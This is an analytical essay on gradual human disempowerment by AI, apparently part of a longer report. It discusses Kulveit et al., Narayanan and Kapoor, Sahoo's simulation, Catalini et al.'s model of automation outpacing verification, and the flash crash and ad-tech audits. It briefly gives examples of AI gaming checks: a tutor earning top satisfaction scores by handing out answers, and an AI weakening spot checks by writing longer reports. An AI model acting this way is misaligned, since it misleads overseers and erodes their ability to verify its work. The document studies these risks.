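While coordinating production, workers also notice harm and sometimes resist it. Hayek's argument applies to the coordination, but a hypothetical coffee farm shows why it doesn't automatically apply to noticing and resisting harm.

When frost destroys part of a coffee crop, the price rises, roasters change their blends and cafés charge a little more. Prices handle this kind of change well. But suppose a farm switches to a cheaper pesticide, which runs off into the stream that supplies a village and makes people there ill. The coffee tastes the same, passes the import tests and may cost slightly less, so a roaster who sees only the price sees an improvement. The price doesn't reflect the villagers' illness because nobody in the supply chain has to pay for it.

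Several workers could still find out. A picker gets blisters, and her children drink from the stream. The storeman sees an unfamiliar label on the drums, a driver passes dead fish at the ford, and an export clerk notices that this year's water certificate is a copy of last year's. None of them is employed to protect the stream, but any of them might complain, refuse to carry on or call a journalist. If enough pickers walk out at harvest time, the crop rots.

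If the farm, the trucks, the sales and the paperwork were automated, the chain would probably respond to frost at least as well as before. It would keep better records of the ripeness of the cherries, the moisture in each sack and the amount of pesticide on each row. But nothing in the chain would detect what was happening to the village unless somebody had put a sensor in the stream and made someone responsible for the readings.

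Society would lose the knowledge that workers have because they are also parents and neighbours who care about things outside their job. The villagers would still know they were ill, but they would no longer have a cousin who had seen the drums. They also couldn't refuse to pick, because they would no longer be doing the work.

A large workforce also provides many separate chances to catch a problem. Suppose 200 people handle the coffee, and each has a 1 percent chance of noticing the pesticide and reporting it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one person reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If only five human supervisors remain, the probability falls to about 5 percent, and each would need a 33 percent chance of catching the problem to match the original workforce. Filling the other 195 jobs with copies of one AI model might not help much, because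 copies tend to miss the same things.

Real workers are not independent either. They may all fear the same manager, so 87 percent is too high, and many farms with human workers have hidden abuses for years. Kulveit and colleagues say that the coffee trade has such problems. An inspector could even find the cause within minutes from an automated farm's pesticide log, if the inspector had access to it and knew to look. Automation could therefore improve the records while removing many of the people who would have given someone a reason to check them.

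### An AI agent for every villager

Kulveit and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, AI delegates that would advocate for people's interests. A loyal delegate could compare the village's clinic visits with spraying dates, request the pesticide log and draft a complaint, all for much less than a lawyer would charge. It might notice the pattern long before the picker did.

But it would need access to the records, and the villagers would need some way to tell whether it was really working for them. The inspectors in Christiano's 2021 story face the same difficulty.

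Resistance is a harder problem than knowledge. The picker's refusal mattered because the farm needed her, but an agent can't withhold labour that nobody wants. It can only appeal to a regulator or a court, so its power depends on whether those bodies work.

A company could also build the resistance into its own systems, for example with a truck that refuses to carry an unapproved chemical. This seems feasible, but the company would have to choose it or the law would have to require it. Many employers would prefer systems that don't resist. Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments may find AI officials attractive because, if properly controlled, these officials would not challenge authority out of personal conviction.

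### Losing understanding or losing bargaining power

Most of the argument for gradual disempowerment would hold even if people could understand society. The citizens of an oil state may know exactly where the money goes and still be unable to do anything about it. People can also keep their influence in a society they don't understand, as long as someone needs their cooperation. Pencil workers, for example, could strike successfully without understanding the pencil economy.

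Kulveit and colleagues also expect society to become hard for people to understand. They describe financial markets too fast for people to take part in and laws that citizens can navigate only with AI's help. In their worst case, people live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. They also expect close supervision of AI labour to fail because the work will be too fast, large and complex. They cite only Christiano's 2019 story for this prediction.

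Still, understanding society becomes more important as people lose bargaining power. At present, a government can get by with a poor understanding of the economy because companies need workers and customers, which lets people protect some of their interests without the government's help. Without that bargaining power, people would have to rely on laws and votes. A legislature can't write a useful rule about pesticide in streams if it doesn't know the pesticide is there. Hayek's objection is therefore a good one for the economy he described, but it gets weaker as people stop making the local decisions he wanted left to them.

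If people wait for clear signs of trouble before taking work back from AI, they may be unable to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a cycle in which companies first let AI write emails and do administrative work, then let it supervise departments and supply chains. The faster AI-run operations become, the more AI everyone else needs to keep up. People lose the skills to take over again, and eventually switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods. Kulveit and colleagues add that skills can decline even before automation begins, because people are reluctant to spend years training for a job that a machine may soon take.

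Each step of this cycle is plausible, but Hendrycks and colleagues assert the cycle without testing it. They compare AI to the power grid, which no country could shut off without immense harm. The comparison supports their case less than they suggest. Societies have depended on electricity for generations but still set its prices, inspect power plants and replace grid operators. They can do so because engineers understand the grid and are needed to run it. People lose control of a machine they depend on when they can no longer change how it runs, and Hendrycks and colleagues would need to show that skills vanish that completely.

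### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered the best-known alternative to this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They argue that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under their control, and that this will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They consider AI important, comparing it to electricity, but expect it to change society slowly and through human institutions, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

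A later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, sets out the reasoning. A new AI capability first has to become a usable product. Then people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. Each stage can only happen so fast. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious disadvantages. AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, so companies and governments have many opportunities to intervene before a capability developed in the laboratory affects society.

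They also argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that many limits on its power should lie outside the AI system, where the system can't remove them by improving itself. An AI purchasing agent with a bad goal, for instance, can do only limited damage if the bank won't release large sums without a human signature.

If they are right about work, the third step of the argument for disempowerment fails. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most future human tasks will involve specifying what AI should do and controlling it. The coffee farm would still have people working there, but with different duties. Whether they could notice the poisoned stream would depend on how many there were and whether their duties took them outside the control room.

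Slow adoption alone doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, because they don't assume sudden leaps in capability, and a slow change can be harder to notice than a fast one. The main disagreement is about what happens to a company that keeps people in control. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to lose to competitors that don't, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to be able to hold every company to limits. Christiano and Critch had a similar disagreement about how much a company is held back by staying understandable to its board.

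The two accounts may also describe different periods. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's. They say they don't know what comes after it, and they compare predicting that now to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Full automation of the economy may belong to that later period. They call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, so it can't reassure anyone who doubts that societies will follow the prescription.

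Their exchange with Scott Alexander, who wrote the battery-company story, did little to settle this. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress towards superintelligence. A central question for him is whether AI can speed up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the answer matters much less than he thinks, because the obstacles to building and using powerful systems are largely outside the systems' technical design. They felt that his response mostly did not address their arguments, and they declined to answer it point by point.

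Other critics object to the word "normal". The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a problem closer to that of the coffee farm. When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed their brains. The writer takes Narayanan to expect AI to make most of the decisions that now fall to someone like Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what human brains would then be for, but admits to possibly having misunderstood him.

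"Specifying and controlling" is a partial answer because it works only if people can specify and control things they no longer do themselves. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan complains that the public misreads rising test scores as a sign that AI agents will soon take everyone's work, though he allows that this may happen. His team at Princeton studies what besides capability determines whether an agent is fit for real use.

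In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject with an essay on the downsides of extraordinary government intervention. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they think that improving ordinary policymaking is hard but important, partly because the democratic process needs it anyway. Their position therefore depends heavily on institutions that can still learn and respond. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, another forum essay, criticises the pessimists for a similar assumption. Its writer thinks that existing models of gradual disempowerment take for granted a society that can still think and function well enough. The essay synthesises other people's work and offers no new data, but if it is right, both camps have assumed that society is in better condition than it is.

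### When nobody can contest the decision

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to explain how institutions might lose that ability. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. The paper is set around 2049, when such systems direct public attention and help governments allocate money.

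The process starts when AI systems that select news to attract attention make urgent, emotional problems look more important than slow structural ones, and governments spend accordingly. A forecaster who should be studying the next financial crisis has to keep working on the current emergency instead, and eventually leaves. Once an institution's expertise falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than handing further decisions to AI. The AI systems continue to pursue the values that people gave them years earlier, and the officials who might have revised those values no longer know how. People still vote, but they can't contest decisions they have no means of understanding, a condition Sahoo calls technical opacity.

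Sahoo turned the account into equations and ran a simulation. Without safeguards, simulated human capacity fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. With procedures for challenging decisions and rules that reserved some attention for high-impact problems, it took 25 to 35 years. These numbers depend on how quickly institutions are assumed to lose and regain expertise. They would be forecasts only if real institutions behaved the same way, and real ones sometimes do the reverse. The highly visible financial crisis of 2008, for example, led the United States to create an Office of Financial Research to watch for the next crisis.

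Sahoo also expects the loss to be hard to see, because people would defend each step as a rational response to technical constraints. A decision too complex to check might even gain legitimacy, because it would look like the product of calculation and nobody could point to a mistake or a motive. A minister who cut a region's funding on a system's recommendation, for example, could present the cut as a technical necessity instead of defending it as a choice.

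A simulation of institutions can't show whether people would accept this. Researchers could test it by giving people the same unwelcome decision, varying whether it comes from an official or a computer and whether it includes reasons they can check, and then counting how many appeal. The Austrian credit case offers weak evidence in each direction. The phone company could point to the score to justify its refusal, but CK still took the matter to the authorities. The effect may be stronger among the officials and companies that use such decisions than among the people who have to live with them.

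## An economic model of work that is cheaper to do than to check

Christiano and Critch disagreed about how much a company loses by staying understandable to its board. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini and colleagues, treats a similar loss as the cost of checking an AI agent's work, which a company will pay only up to a point. The paper is dated February 2026, and MIT Sloan, Catalini's business school, describes it as a working paper. It is theoretical and models an economy in which doing a task gets much cheaper but checking it doesn't.

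### Two costs

Every task in the model has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The first is:

cost to automate = information entropy ÷ (compute × knowledge)

Information entropy here stands in for how many things a system must measure to do the task well. Choosing a business strategy takes far more measurements than spotting a misprint. Compute is computing power. Knowledge is everything on record that the system can learn from, whether public, like scientific papers, or private, like a law firm's old contracts.

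Suppose a task has an entropy of 6,000, and the economy has 10 units of compute and 5 of knowledge. Automating the task costs 6,000 ÷ (10 × 5), or 120. If a worker costs 100, the firm keeps the worker. When compute doubles, the cost of automation falls to 60 and the firm automates the task.

The second cost is:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time before anyone learns whether the work was good. A programmer sees some errors in milliseconds, while an investor in start-ups may wait years. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out. With a wage of 100, a delay of 10 and experience of 5, checking costs 200. Better computers alone do not lower this cost.

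Hiring better experts may not lower the cost either. If the firm hires someone with twice the experience at three times the wage, checking takes half as long, but its cost rises from 200 to 300 (300 × 10 ÷ 10). If the wage had only doubled, the cost would have stayed at 200, so the cost rises only when pay increases faster than experience. Catalini and colleagues think this could happen with top experts and call it a "verification cost disease", but they don't estimate how common it is.

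The formula treats delay oddly. An engineer may need only a week to review the plans for a building, but if a fault could take ten years to appear, the formula bases the cost of checking on the ten years. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that whoever approves the work is liable until the result is known. But an engineer who could be sued in ten years doesn't charge ten years' salary, because she buys insurance and goes on to review other buildings. Where insurance is available, the formula probably overstates by a wide margin the cost of checking work whose results take years to appear.

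### Four zones of work

A firm automates a task when the machine costs less than the worker. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it will pay for a check. These two tests divide all work into four zones. The last column of the table shows how ten equally important tasks might be spread across the zones.

| Zone | Cheap to automate | Affordable to check | Tasks out of ten |
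|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | yes | yes | 4 |
| Runaway risk | yes | no | 2 |
| Human artisan | no | yes | 2 |
| Pure tacit | no | no | 2 |

Mathematical proofs can fall in the safe zone, because people can confirm that a proof is right without knowing how the machine found it. So the model requires someone who can tell a good result from a bad one at a price the firm will pay, but no one has to understand the machine or even all of its work. Large amounts of AI-written software are moving into the runaway zone. MIT Sloan reports that reviewers can't read it all and that often "the code ships anyway".

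The paper defines agent measurability as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate, and human measurability as the share that people can affordably check. The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is agent measurability minus human measurability.

In the example, six of the ten tasks are cheap to automate and six are affordable to check, so both measurabilities are 60 percent and the gap is zero. But only four tasks are both, so the verifiable share is 40 percent. The other two tasks that machines can do cheaply are too expensive for anyone to check.

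### Why the gap can mislead

The tasks that are cheap to automate are the safe ones plus the runaway ones. The tasks that people can affordably check are the safe ones plus the artisan ones. Subtract one from the other and the safe tasks cancel out:

measurability gap = runaway share − artisan share

The gap therefore equals the unchecked share only when the artisan zone is empty, meaning every task people can affordably check is also cheap to automate. Otherwise, the gap is smaller than the unchecked share by the size of the artisan zone.

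Catalini and colleagues concede that the gap can be negative and that the danger comes from the runaway tasks. They keep the gap as a gauge because they expect machines to eventually be able to do nearly everything, at which point the artisan zone will disappear and the gap will equal the share of runaway tasks. Until then, the gap could badly mislead anyone who relied on it. If AI learned to do the two artisan tasks, the gap would rise from zero to 20 percent, although people could still check both. If a new instrument let people check the two pure tacit tasks, which no machine does, the gap would fall to minus 20 percent, but people would still be unable to check the two runaway tasks.

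Knowing both totals doesn't solve this. If six of ten tasks can be automated and six can be checked, between zero and four could be automated and unchecked, depending on how many tasks are in both groups. To track the risk, a government would have to ask whether each kind of task can be automated and whether it can be checked, then count the overlap.

The problem also affects the rest of the model. The alignment of the economy's AI agents is scored from 0 to 1, and the score rises with human oversight and falls when the gap is positive. In the ten-task example the gap is zero, so any steady amount of oversight would eventually raise the score to 1, even though a third of the machines' work goes unchecked. Replacing the gap with the runaway share would be a simple fix.

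### How people could get worse at checking

Catalini and colleagues argue that automation erodes the expertise needed to supervise it, a problem they call the missing junior loop. People learn to judge work by doing it. A junior accountant who has reconciled hundreds of accounts notices when one looks wrong. If AI does the reconciling, the firm saves a junior accountant's salary but later lacks a senior accountant who can check the AI's work.

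In the simple version of the model, the stock of experience settles at (routine work + deliberate practice) ÷ the rate at which experience is lost. With 0.4 units of routine work, 0.1 of practice and a loss of 10 percent a year, experience settles at 5, as in the first example. If AI takes over half of the routine work, experience settles at 3, and the cost of checking rises from 200 to 333. After seven years, experience has fallen only halfway to its new level, so a firm can stop training juniors and see little wrong for most of a decade. To prevent the decline, people would have to triple their practice, for example in simulators.

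The paper acknowledges that simulators have a limit. If a simulator could reproduce a task perfectly, an AI system could learn the task from it too.

This calculation holds the wage at 100 and conflicts with the earlier point about expensive experts. If pay rises faster than skill, losing skill should make checking cheaper. The two arguments are consistent only if experts' pay also depends on their scarcity, so that the few who remain can charge more. That is plausible, but Catalini and colleagues take wages as given in their core model and don't work out how they would change.

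As evidence for the missing junior loop, they cite a 2025 finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers. The losses were concentrated where AI mostly automates tasks instead of assisting with them. They also cite research on robotic surgery, in which trainees had to find unofficial ways to learn skills they could no longer pick up during ordinary operations. Both findings fit the first half of the argument, that juniors lose chances to learn, but don't show that the profession later became worse at catching mistakes.

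Senior experts have a different problem, the "codifier's curse". Whenever an expert corrects an AI system, the firm can record the correction and use it as training data. If these corrections raise the stock of knowledge from 5 to 7.5, the cost of automating the task in the earlier example falls from 120 to 80 without any new computers, and the machine replaces the worker. Experts as a group might do better by keeping their knowledge to themselves, but each has reason to sell it, since somebody else will if they don't.

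The same records could also make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues recommend building libraries of past failures and disputes, so that a checker can recognise a familiar problem instead of waiting years for the result. The model leaves open whether an hour of expert correction improves the machine's work more than it improves its supervisors' ability to check that work.

### Who pays when nobody checks

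Skipping a check can be sensible for a firm but harmful overall. Suppose a check costs $200 and would prevent $1,000 of expected harm. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would do the check. A firm that had to pay for only a tenth would expect to pay $100, so it would save money by skipping the check, and customers and strangers would bear the other $900. Checking can also help other firms, which learn about the fault without finding it themselves, and nobody pays the first firm for that. The paper's main remedy is to make firms liable for more of the damage.

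Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues call this one a "Trojan Horse" because the bad work looks good when it arrives. One of their examples is an AI tutor that gets excellent satisfaction scores by giving pupils the answers. Another is an investment fund that reports steady profits while building up a risk that ordinary measures don't detect. This is Goodhart's law again, and the money is gone by the time anyone sees the damage.

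If enough of this work accumulates, the result is what the paper calls a hollow economy. Machines trade, write code and file lawsuits in enormous volume, and the official figures look excellent, but people get less and less that is useful to them, and the systems they depend on become fragile. Catalini and colleagues expect this to end in a sudden breakdown. A hollow economy resembles Critch's production web, but it can arise even if every company keeps selling to people. It is enough that checking costs each firm more than it would lose by not checking.

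One precedent they offer is Zillow, the American property company whose pricing software systematically overvalued houses until its home-buying business collapsed in 2021. The case shows that a firm can act on bad automated judgments for some time before it sees the results. It is weaker evidence for the externality, because Zillow itself bore the losses from its bad purchases and so already had good reason to check.

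### What the model takes for granted

The widening gap is the paper's central prediction, and much of it follows directly from the choice of formulas. In the model, more compute lowers the cost of automating every task without limit, so with enough compute machines can do everything cheaply. Checking depends on human experience, which is limited. It follows from these two premises that machines' ability to do work will outgrow people's ability to check it, but whether the premises are true is a factual question.

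The model also assumes that unchecked work is worth nothing. Suppose machines do 60 units of work, spread evenly over the six automatable tasks in the earlier example, and people check 40 of them. Only those 40 count towards the economy's output. Of the other 20, only the misaligned part is treated as harmful, which is 2 units if the alignment score is 0.9. The remaining 18 units did what people wanted but still count for nothing, even though an invoice with the right total is just as useful if nobody reviewed it. The assumption makes unchecked automation look considerably worse than it would be if most of the work were sound.

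The assumption that unchecked work adds nothing to output also conflicts with the paper's description of a hollow economy, in which measured output booms. The equations use one quantity for both real and measured output, so work that adds nothing to real output can't inflate the measured figures either. A model of a deceptive boom would need a separate quantity for each.

Catalini and colleagues don't fit the core model or its extensions to data. The numbers behind their charts are illustrative, and they leave the full mathematics of the extensions to a later version. So the model can be used to explain why checking might fall behind, but not to estimate how far behind it is or when the loss would become serious. The model's argument has still reached policymakers through Wu (2026), who presented it in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* at a California state senator's town hall in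 July.

One remedy Catalini and colleagues recommend is using blockchains and cryptocurrencies to prove where a piece of work came from. This calls for some caution, partly because Catalini founded MIT's Cryptoeconomics Lab and helped create Diem, Facebook's abandoned digital currency. His background doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but the equations don't require a blockchain. Any trustworthy record that made checking cheaper would have the same effect.

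### Is human time really the limit?

*Epistemic Throughput* (2026), a mathematical study of how to draw conclusions when attention is scarce, lends some support to the paper's premise about human time, since it also assumes that careful checking doesn't scale. It proposes that people sort the material quickly first and save careful checks for whatever looks most important.

Sorting can help reviewers find many more errors. Suppose a firm has 1,000 documents, 50 of which contain serious errors, and its staff have time to read 100. They would find about 5 of the bad ones by choosing at random, but 25 if a rough filter put half of the bad ones among the 100 they read. Catalini and colleagues accept that firms will have to sample, but their formula treats each task as either affordable to check or not, so it doesn't account for a firm getting better at choosing what to read. AI might do some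 of the sorting. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), for example, uses it to discard wrong mathematical solutions before experts see the rest.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models what a reader can conclude about an AI-written document when a sample of it turns out to be correct. A sample of fixed size proves less about a longer document, especially when errors are rare. If a report makes 20 claims and one is false, someone who checks five at random will miss it 75 percent of the time. If it makes 200 claims and one is false, someone who checks five will miss it 97.5 percent of the time. An AI system can therefore make a check weaker by writing longer reports, even if it makes no more mistakes, and a firm that passes the same number of spot checks every year may be learning less from them.

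How long a check takes also depends on how the work is presented. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author sets out an argument once, while every later reader has to reconstruct it, so a little more care by the author saves time for every reader. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of when companies will assemble their work from AI components, adds that where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it, it should get easier as the tools improve. The model can accommodate both points, since Catalini and colleagues let better tools shorten the feedback delay. But they treat better tools as something society must choose to pay for, while automation gets cheaper by itself. They may be right, though it would help to know how much money is going into checking tools and how much into automation.

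### Rival accounts of judgement

Few detailed criticisms of the paper have been published. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, the introduction to an interview with Catalini, criticizes the paper for being less simple than promised but praises its clarity about the problem. Work by economists who model people's role differently is more informative.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, treat AI as a tool that a person uses to improve something in repeated steps. The tool replaces skill in carrying out the work. It always raises the value of one kind of judgement, noticing that something could be improved, but not necessarily the value of another, knowing the right action in a given situation. For example, a shop owner who notices that customers leave when the queue gets long gains from having AI design a new layout, which nobody would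 have requested if she hadn't noticed the problem.

Catalini and colleagues reply that AI agents will learn to notice such opportunities too. They also argue that judging and checking scale differently. A manager may recognise good work and still be unable to inspect the work of a hundred agents at once. The second reply is stronger because it holds even if AI never acquires her judgement. The first is a forecast, and if it is wrong, people will keep a role in choosing what to do as well as in checking the results.

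Both accounts contain little about the individual employee who decides whether to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much work to hand over to AI and how carefully to check the results. Obvious errors are easy to find, but subtle ones may require redoing the calculation or calling an expert. In this model, a small change in circumstances can make a worker switch abruptly from checking carefully to not checking at all. The worker's interests also differ from the employer's, so a company could be willing to pay for checks that its staff quietly skip. If real workplaces behave like this, checking may drop suddenly as the gap widens, and a firm may get little warning.

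*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) likewise compares the benefits of checking with its costs. Its examples range from clinical medicine, where checking remains intact, through legal practice, where penalties keep it worthwhile, to online platforms that reward content regardless of its source. It cites an examination of 300 submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, in which at least 50 contained invented references that three to five expert reviewers had missed. Looking up one reference takes a minute or two, but the number of references made checking them all impractical. An account that considers only the cost of checking a single task would miss this.

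The most developed alternative, Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), models peer review at scientific journals. It sets out to formalize the argument of Catalini and colleagues in that setting, and arrives at a narrower result. Researchers in the model know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only how ambitious it looks. Ambition used to indicate quality because weak researchers found it hard to imitate, but AI makes imitation easy. To keep telling strong work from weak, the editor has to demand still more ambitious papers, which take reviewers longer to check. Reviewers' time also produces less, so they volunteer less of it. Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

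Achim cites figures that show some of this. In one large submission system, invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share that researchers accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024. The number of accepted invitations therefore seems to have barely changed, roughly as one would expect if human time were the limit. Much of the decline came before AI could write a passable paper, though, so AI can't be the whole cause.

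Achim also finds that if the editor could see the quality of the work directly, cheap production would do no harm and might increase both the supply of reviewers and the amount of verified knowledge. So in his model, work that is cheaper to do than to check causes damage only when it also destroys the signs people used to decide what deserved a closer look. He leaves open whether society ends up worse off overall, since cheaper research is a benefit in itself.

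Employers seem to have run into the same problem. Achim cites a study by Galdin and Silbert, who found that generative AI made tailored job applications less informative and made it harder for employers to identify the stronger candidates. A careful cover letter used to show that the applicant had made an effort. An employer who now receives two hundred careful letters has to interview more people, find another signal, or guess.

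## Three earlier cases: a stock market, online advertising and a welfare system

People have already failed to keep track of automated systems they were responsible for. In three well-documented cases, investigators later went through the records to find out what had gone wrong. American regulators spent nearly five months reconstructing a few minutes of trading. British advertisers hired accountants to find out where their money went. An Australian Royal Commission investigated a welfare system that had unlawfully demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people.

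Matching each case to one of the four conditions is about half right. In this matching, the stock market produced more data than anyone could understand in time, private companies held the records of online advertising and wouldn't or couldn't share them, and officials ignored objections to the welfare system's rule, which anyone could understand.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices had been falling for most of the day because investors were worried about Greek government debt. At 2:42 in the afternoon, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down just over 300 points. It lost about 600 more in the next five minutes, and twenty minutes later it had regained most of them. At its lowest it was down 998.5 points, or about 9 percent, and roughly $1 trillion of market value had briefly disappeared.

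Regulators traced the fall to the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. Investors who own shares often sell E-Minis as insurance, because the sale makes money if share prices drop. The table mostly follows *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the final report by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares.

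| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for its shares. Whatever the price, the program tries to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3 percent. Traders who buy it and sell matching shares spread the fall to the stock market. |
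| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose software buys and quickly resells, trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than before. |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software stops trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The E-Mini steadies and then starts to recover. |
| 2:47 | The Dow is down nearly 1,000 points for the day. |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back at ordinary prices. |

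The fund company's program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. For example, if traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would offer 900 for sale in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts among themselves until the volume reached 20,000, the program would offer 1,800, even though no new investors had arrived to buy them.

In the last half-second before the pause, the E-Mini fell 12.75 points on sales of just 1,100 contracts. Almost half of that drop took five thousandths of a second. Nobody could have intervened at that speed, so the exchange's software paused trading under a rule that people had written beforehand.

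About 14 percent of securities fell further than the broad market, according to CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and some fell much further. As prices dropped, many trading firms' systems shut themselves off, leaving few buyers. Other investors had placed orders to sell at whatever price they could get. The only remaining bids for some shares were "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers had posted to satisfy a rule requiring them to offer some price, never expecting anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent. The instructions had all worked as written, as they had with the two online shops that drove up each other's prices.

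### Five months to explain a few minutes

The preliminary report appeared twelve days after the crash and offered six working hypotheses but no settled cause. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC had by then reviewed data on more than 19 billion traded shares and the best prices for over 7,800 securities on each exchange in each millisecond of the day. *FX comment* still called the results "not very illuminating". The final report followed on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to the release dates in CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

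The amount of data was one difficulty, and collecting it was another. CFTC and SEC staff complained that the process was "neither standardized nor fully automated", since exchanges and traders kept their records in different forms. During the crash, many traders also had too little current data. According to ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010), the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities arrived at least 5 to 20 seconds late for more than five minutes from 2:44.

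Within a day, the futures exchange disputed the official explanation, pointing out that the fund company's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of that day's E-Mini trading and that the company had sold more than half of them while the market was rising. The data company Nanex matched the fund's 6,438 trades to the exchange's records and found that its program had always asked for slightly more than buyers were bidding and waited for someone to accept. This weakens the official account but doesn't refute it, because a patient seller can take buyers who would otherwise have bought from somebody else.

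In a June 2010 survey, over 80 percent of American financial advisers blamed the flash crash mainly on overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, a study by a CFTC economist and several academics, tested this explanation using an audit trail that showed which account was behind every E-Mini trade. It concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash" and had traded much as they had on the three previous days. A large, brief shortage of long-term buyers triggered the crash, although high-frequency traders made the fall worse by rushing to sell ahead of everyone else.

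In April 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. Shortly before the crash, he used an automated program to place large sell orders that he planned to cancel, which made it look as if far more people wanted to sell. The orders were worth about $200 million, and he replaced or modified them 19,000 times. The CFTC held him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. His plea does not establish that he caused the crash, and one journalist compared blaming him to blaming lightning for a fire. The authorities took almost five years to publicly link him to the crash.

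Researchers also disagree about whether there was a warning. A 2011 paper claimed that a measure of one-sided trading reached a record high an hour before the crash. The economists Andersen and Bondarenko later recalculated one version of the measure and found higher readings on 71 earlier days.

The market therefore met the first condition reasonably well, and regulators had the power to obtain the records. Understanding the records was harder, and some of their interpretation is still disputed. Exchanges nevertheless acted long before anyone had settled on a cause. By 16 June, all 404 S&P 500 companies listed in New York had an automatic trading pause. A single record of trading across the whole market took much longer to build. Regulators started work on one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, in 2012, and it was still facing delays in 2015.

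### Where the advertising money went

When someone opens a news page, software usually auctions the advertising space on it while the page loads. This is called programmatic advertising, and as of 2020 it accounted for almost 90 percent of digital display ads, according to Marketing Week's *Second programmatic supply chain study reveals ‘big step forward’ in transparency*. The advertiser's agency bids through a buying platform, and the publisher offers its space through a selling platform. Other companies supply data about readers or check that the ad appeared, and each intermediary takes a fee.

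In January 2018, members of ISBA, which represents British advertisers, asked what this supply chain looked like and how much of their money reached the publishers. ISBA commissioned the accountants PwC to trace ads from 15 advertisers, including Tesco and Nestlé, to 12 publishers, including the Guardian. The members got an answer 28 months after asking. PwC had found 290 different routes between the advertisers and the publishers (ISBA, 2020).

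Publishers received 51p of every £1 spent. Agencies took 7p, buying platforms 8p and selling platforms 8p. Another 10p went on data, checking tools and other technology for advertisers, and 1p on other technology for publishers. PwC could not account for the remaining 15p, which it called the "unknown delta". This money went missing between the buying and selling platforms. For example, a buying platform might record winning bids of £10 while the selling platform recorded income of £8, leaving £2 unexplained.

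The missing money might have gone on hidden fees, currency conversion or the resale of advertising space between technology companies, or the data might have been faulty. Digital Content Next's *New ISBA research challenges the programmatic supply chain* (2020) noted that nothing the companies handed over accounted for it. The missing share ranged from nothing to 86 percent on individual routes.

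These figures make the chain look more traceable than it was. PwC could calculate the missing 15 percent only where it could match the buyer's record of an ad to the seller's. It matched 31 million of 267 million impressions (single showings of an ad), or 12 percent, and couldn't follow the money behind the rest.

The 51 percent, the best-known result of a two-year audit, also depends on the choice of average, which makes it a little hard to interpret. PwC gave every route the same weight, however many ads it carried. Individual publishers received between 49 and 67 percent of what advertisers spent with them, and the simple average for the twelve publishers is about 58 percent.

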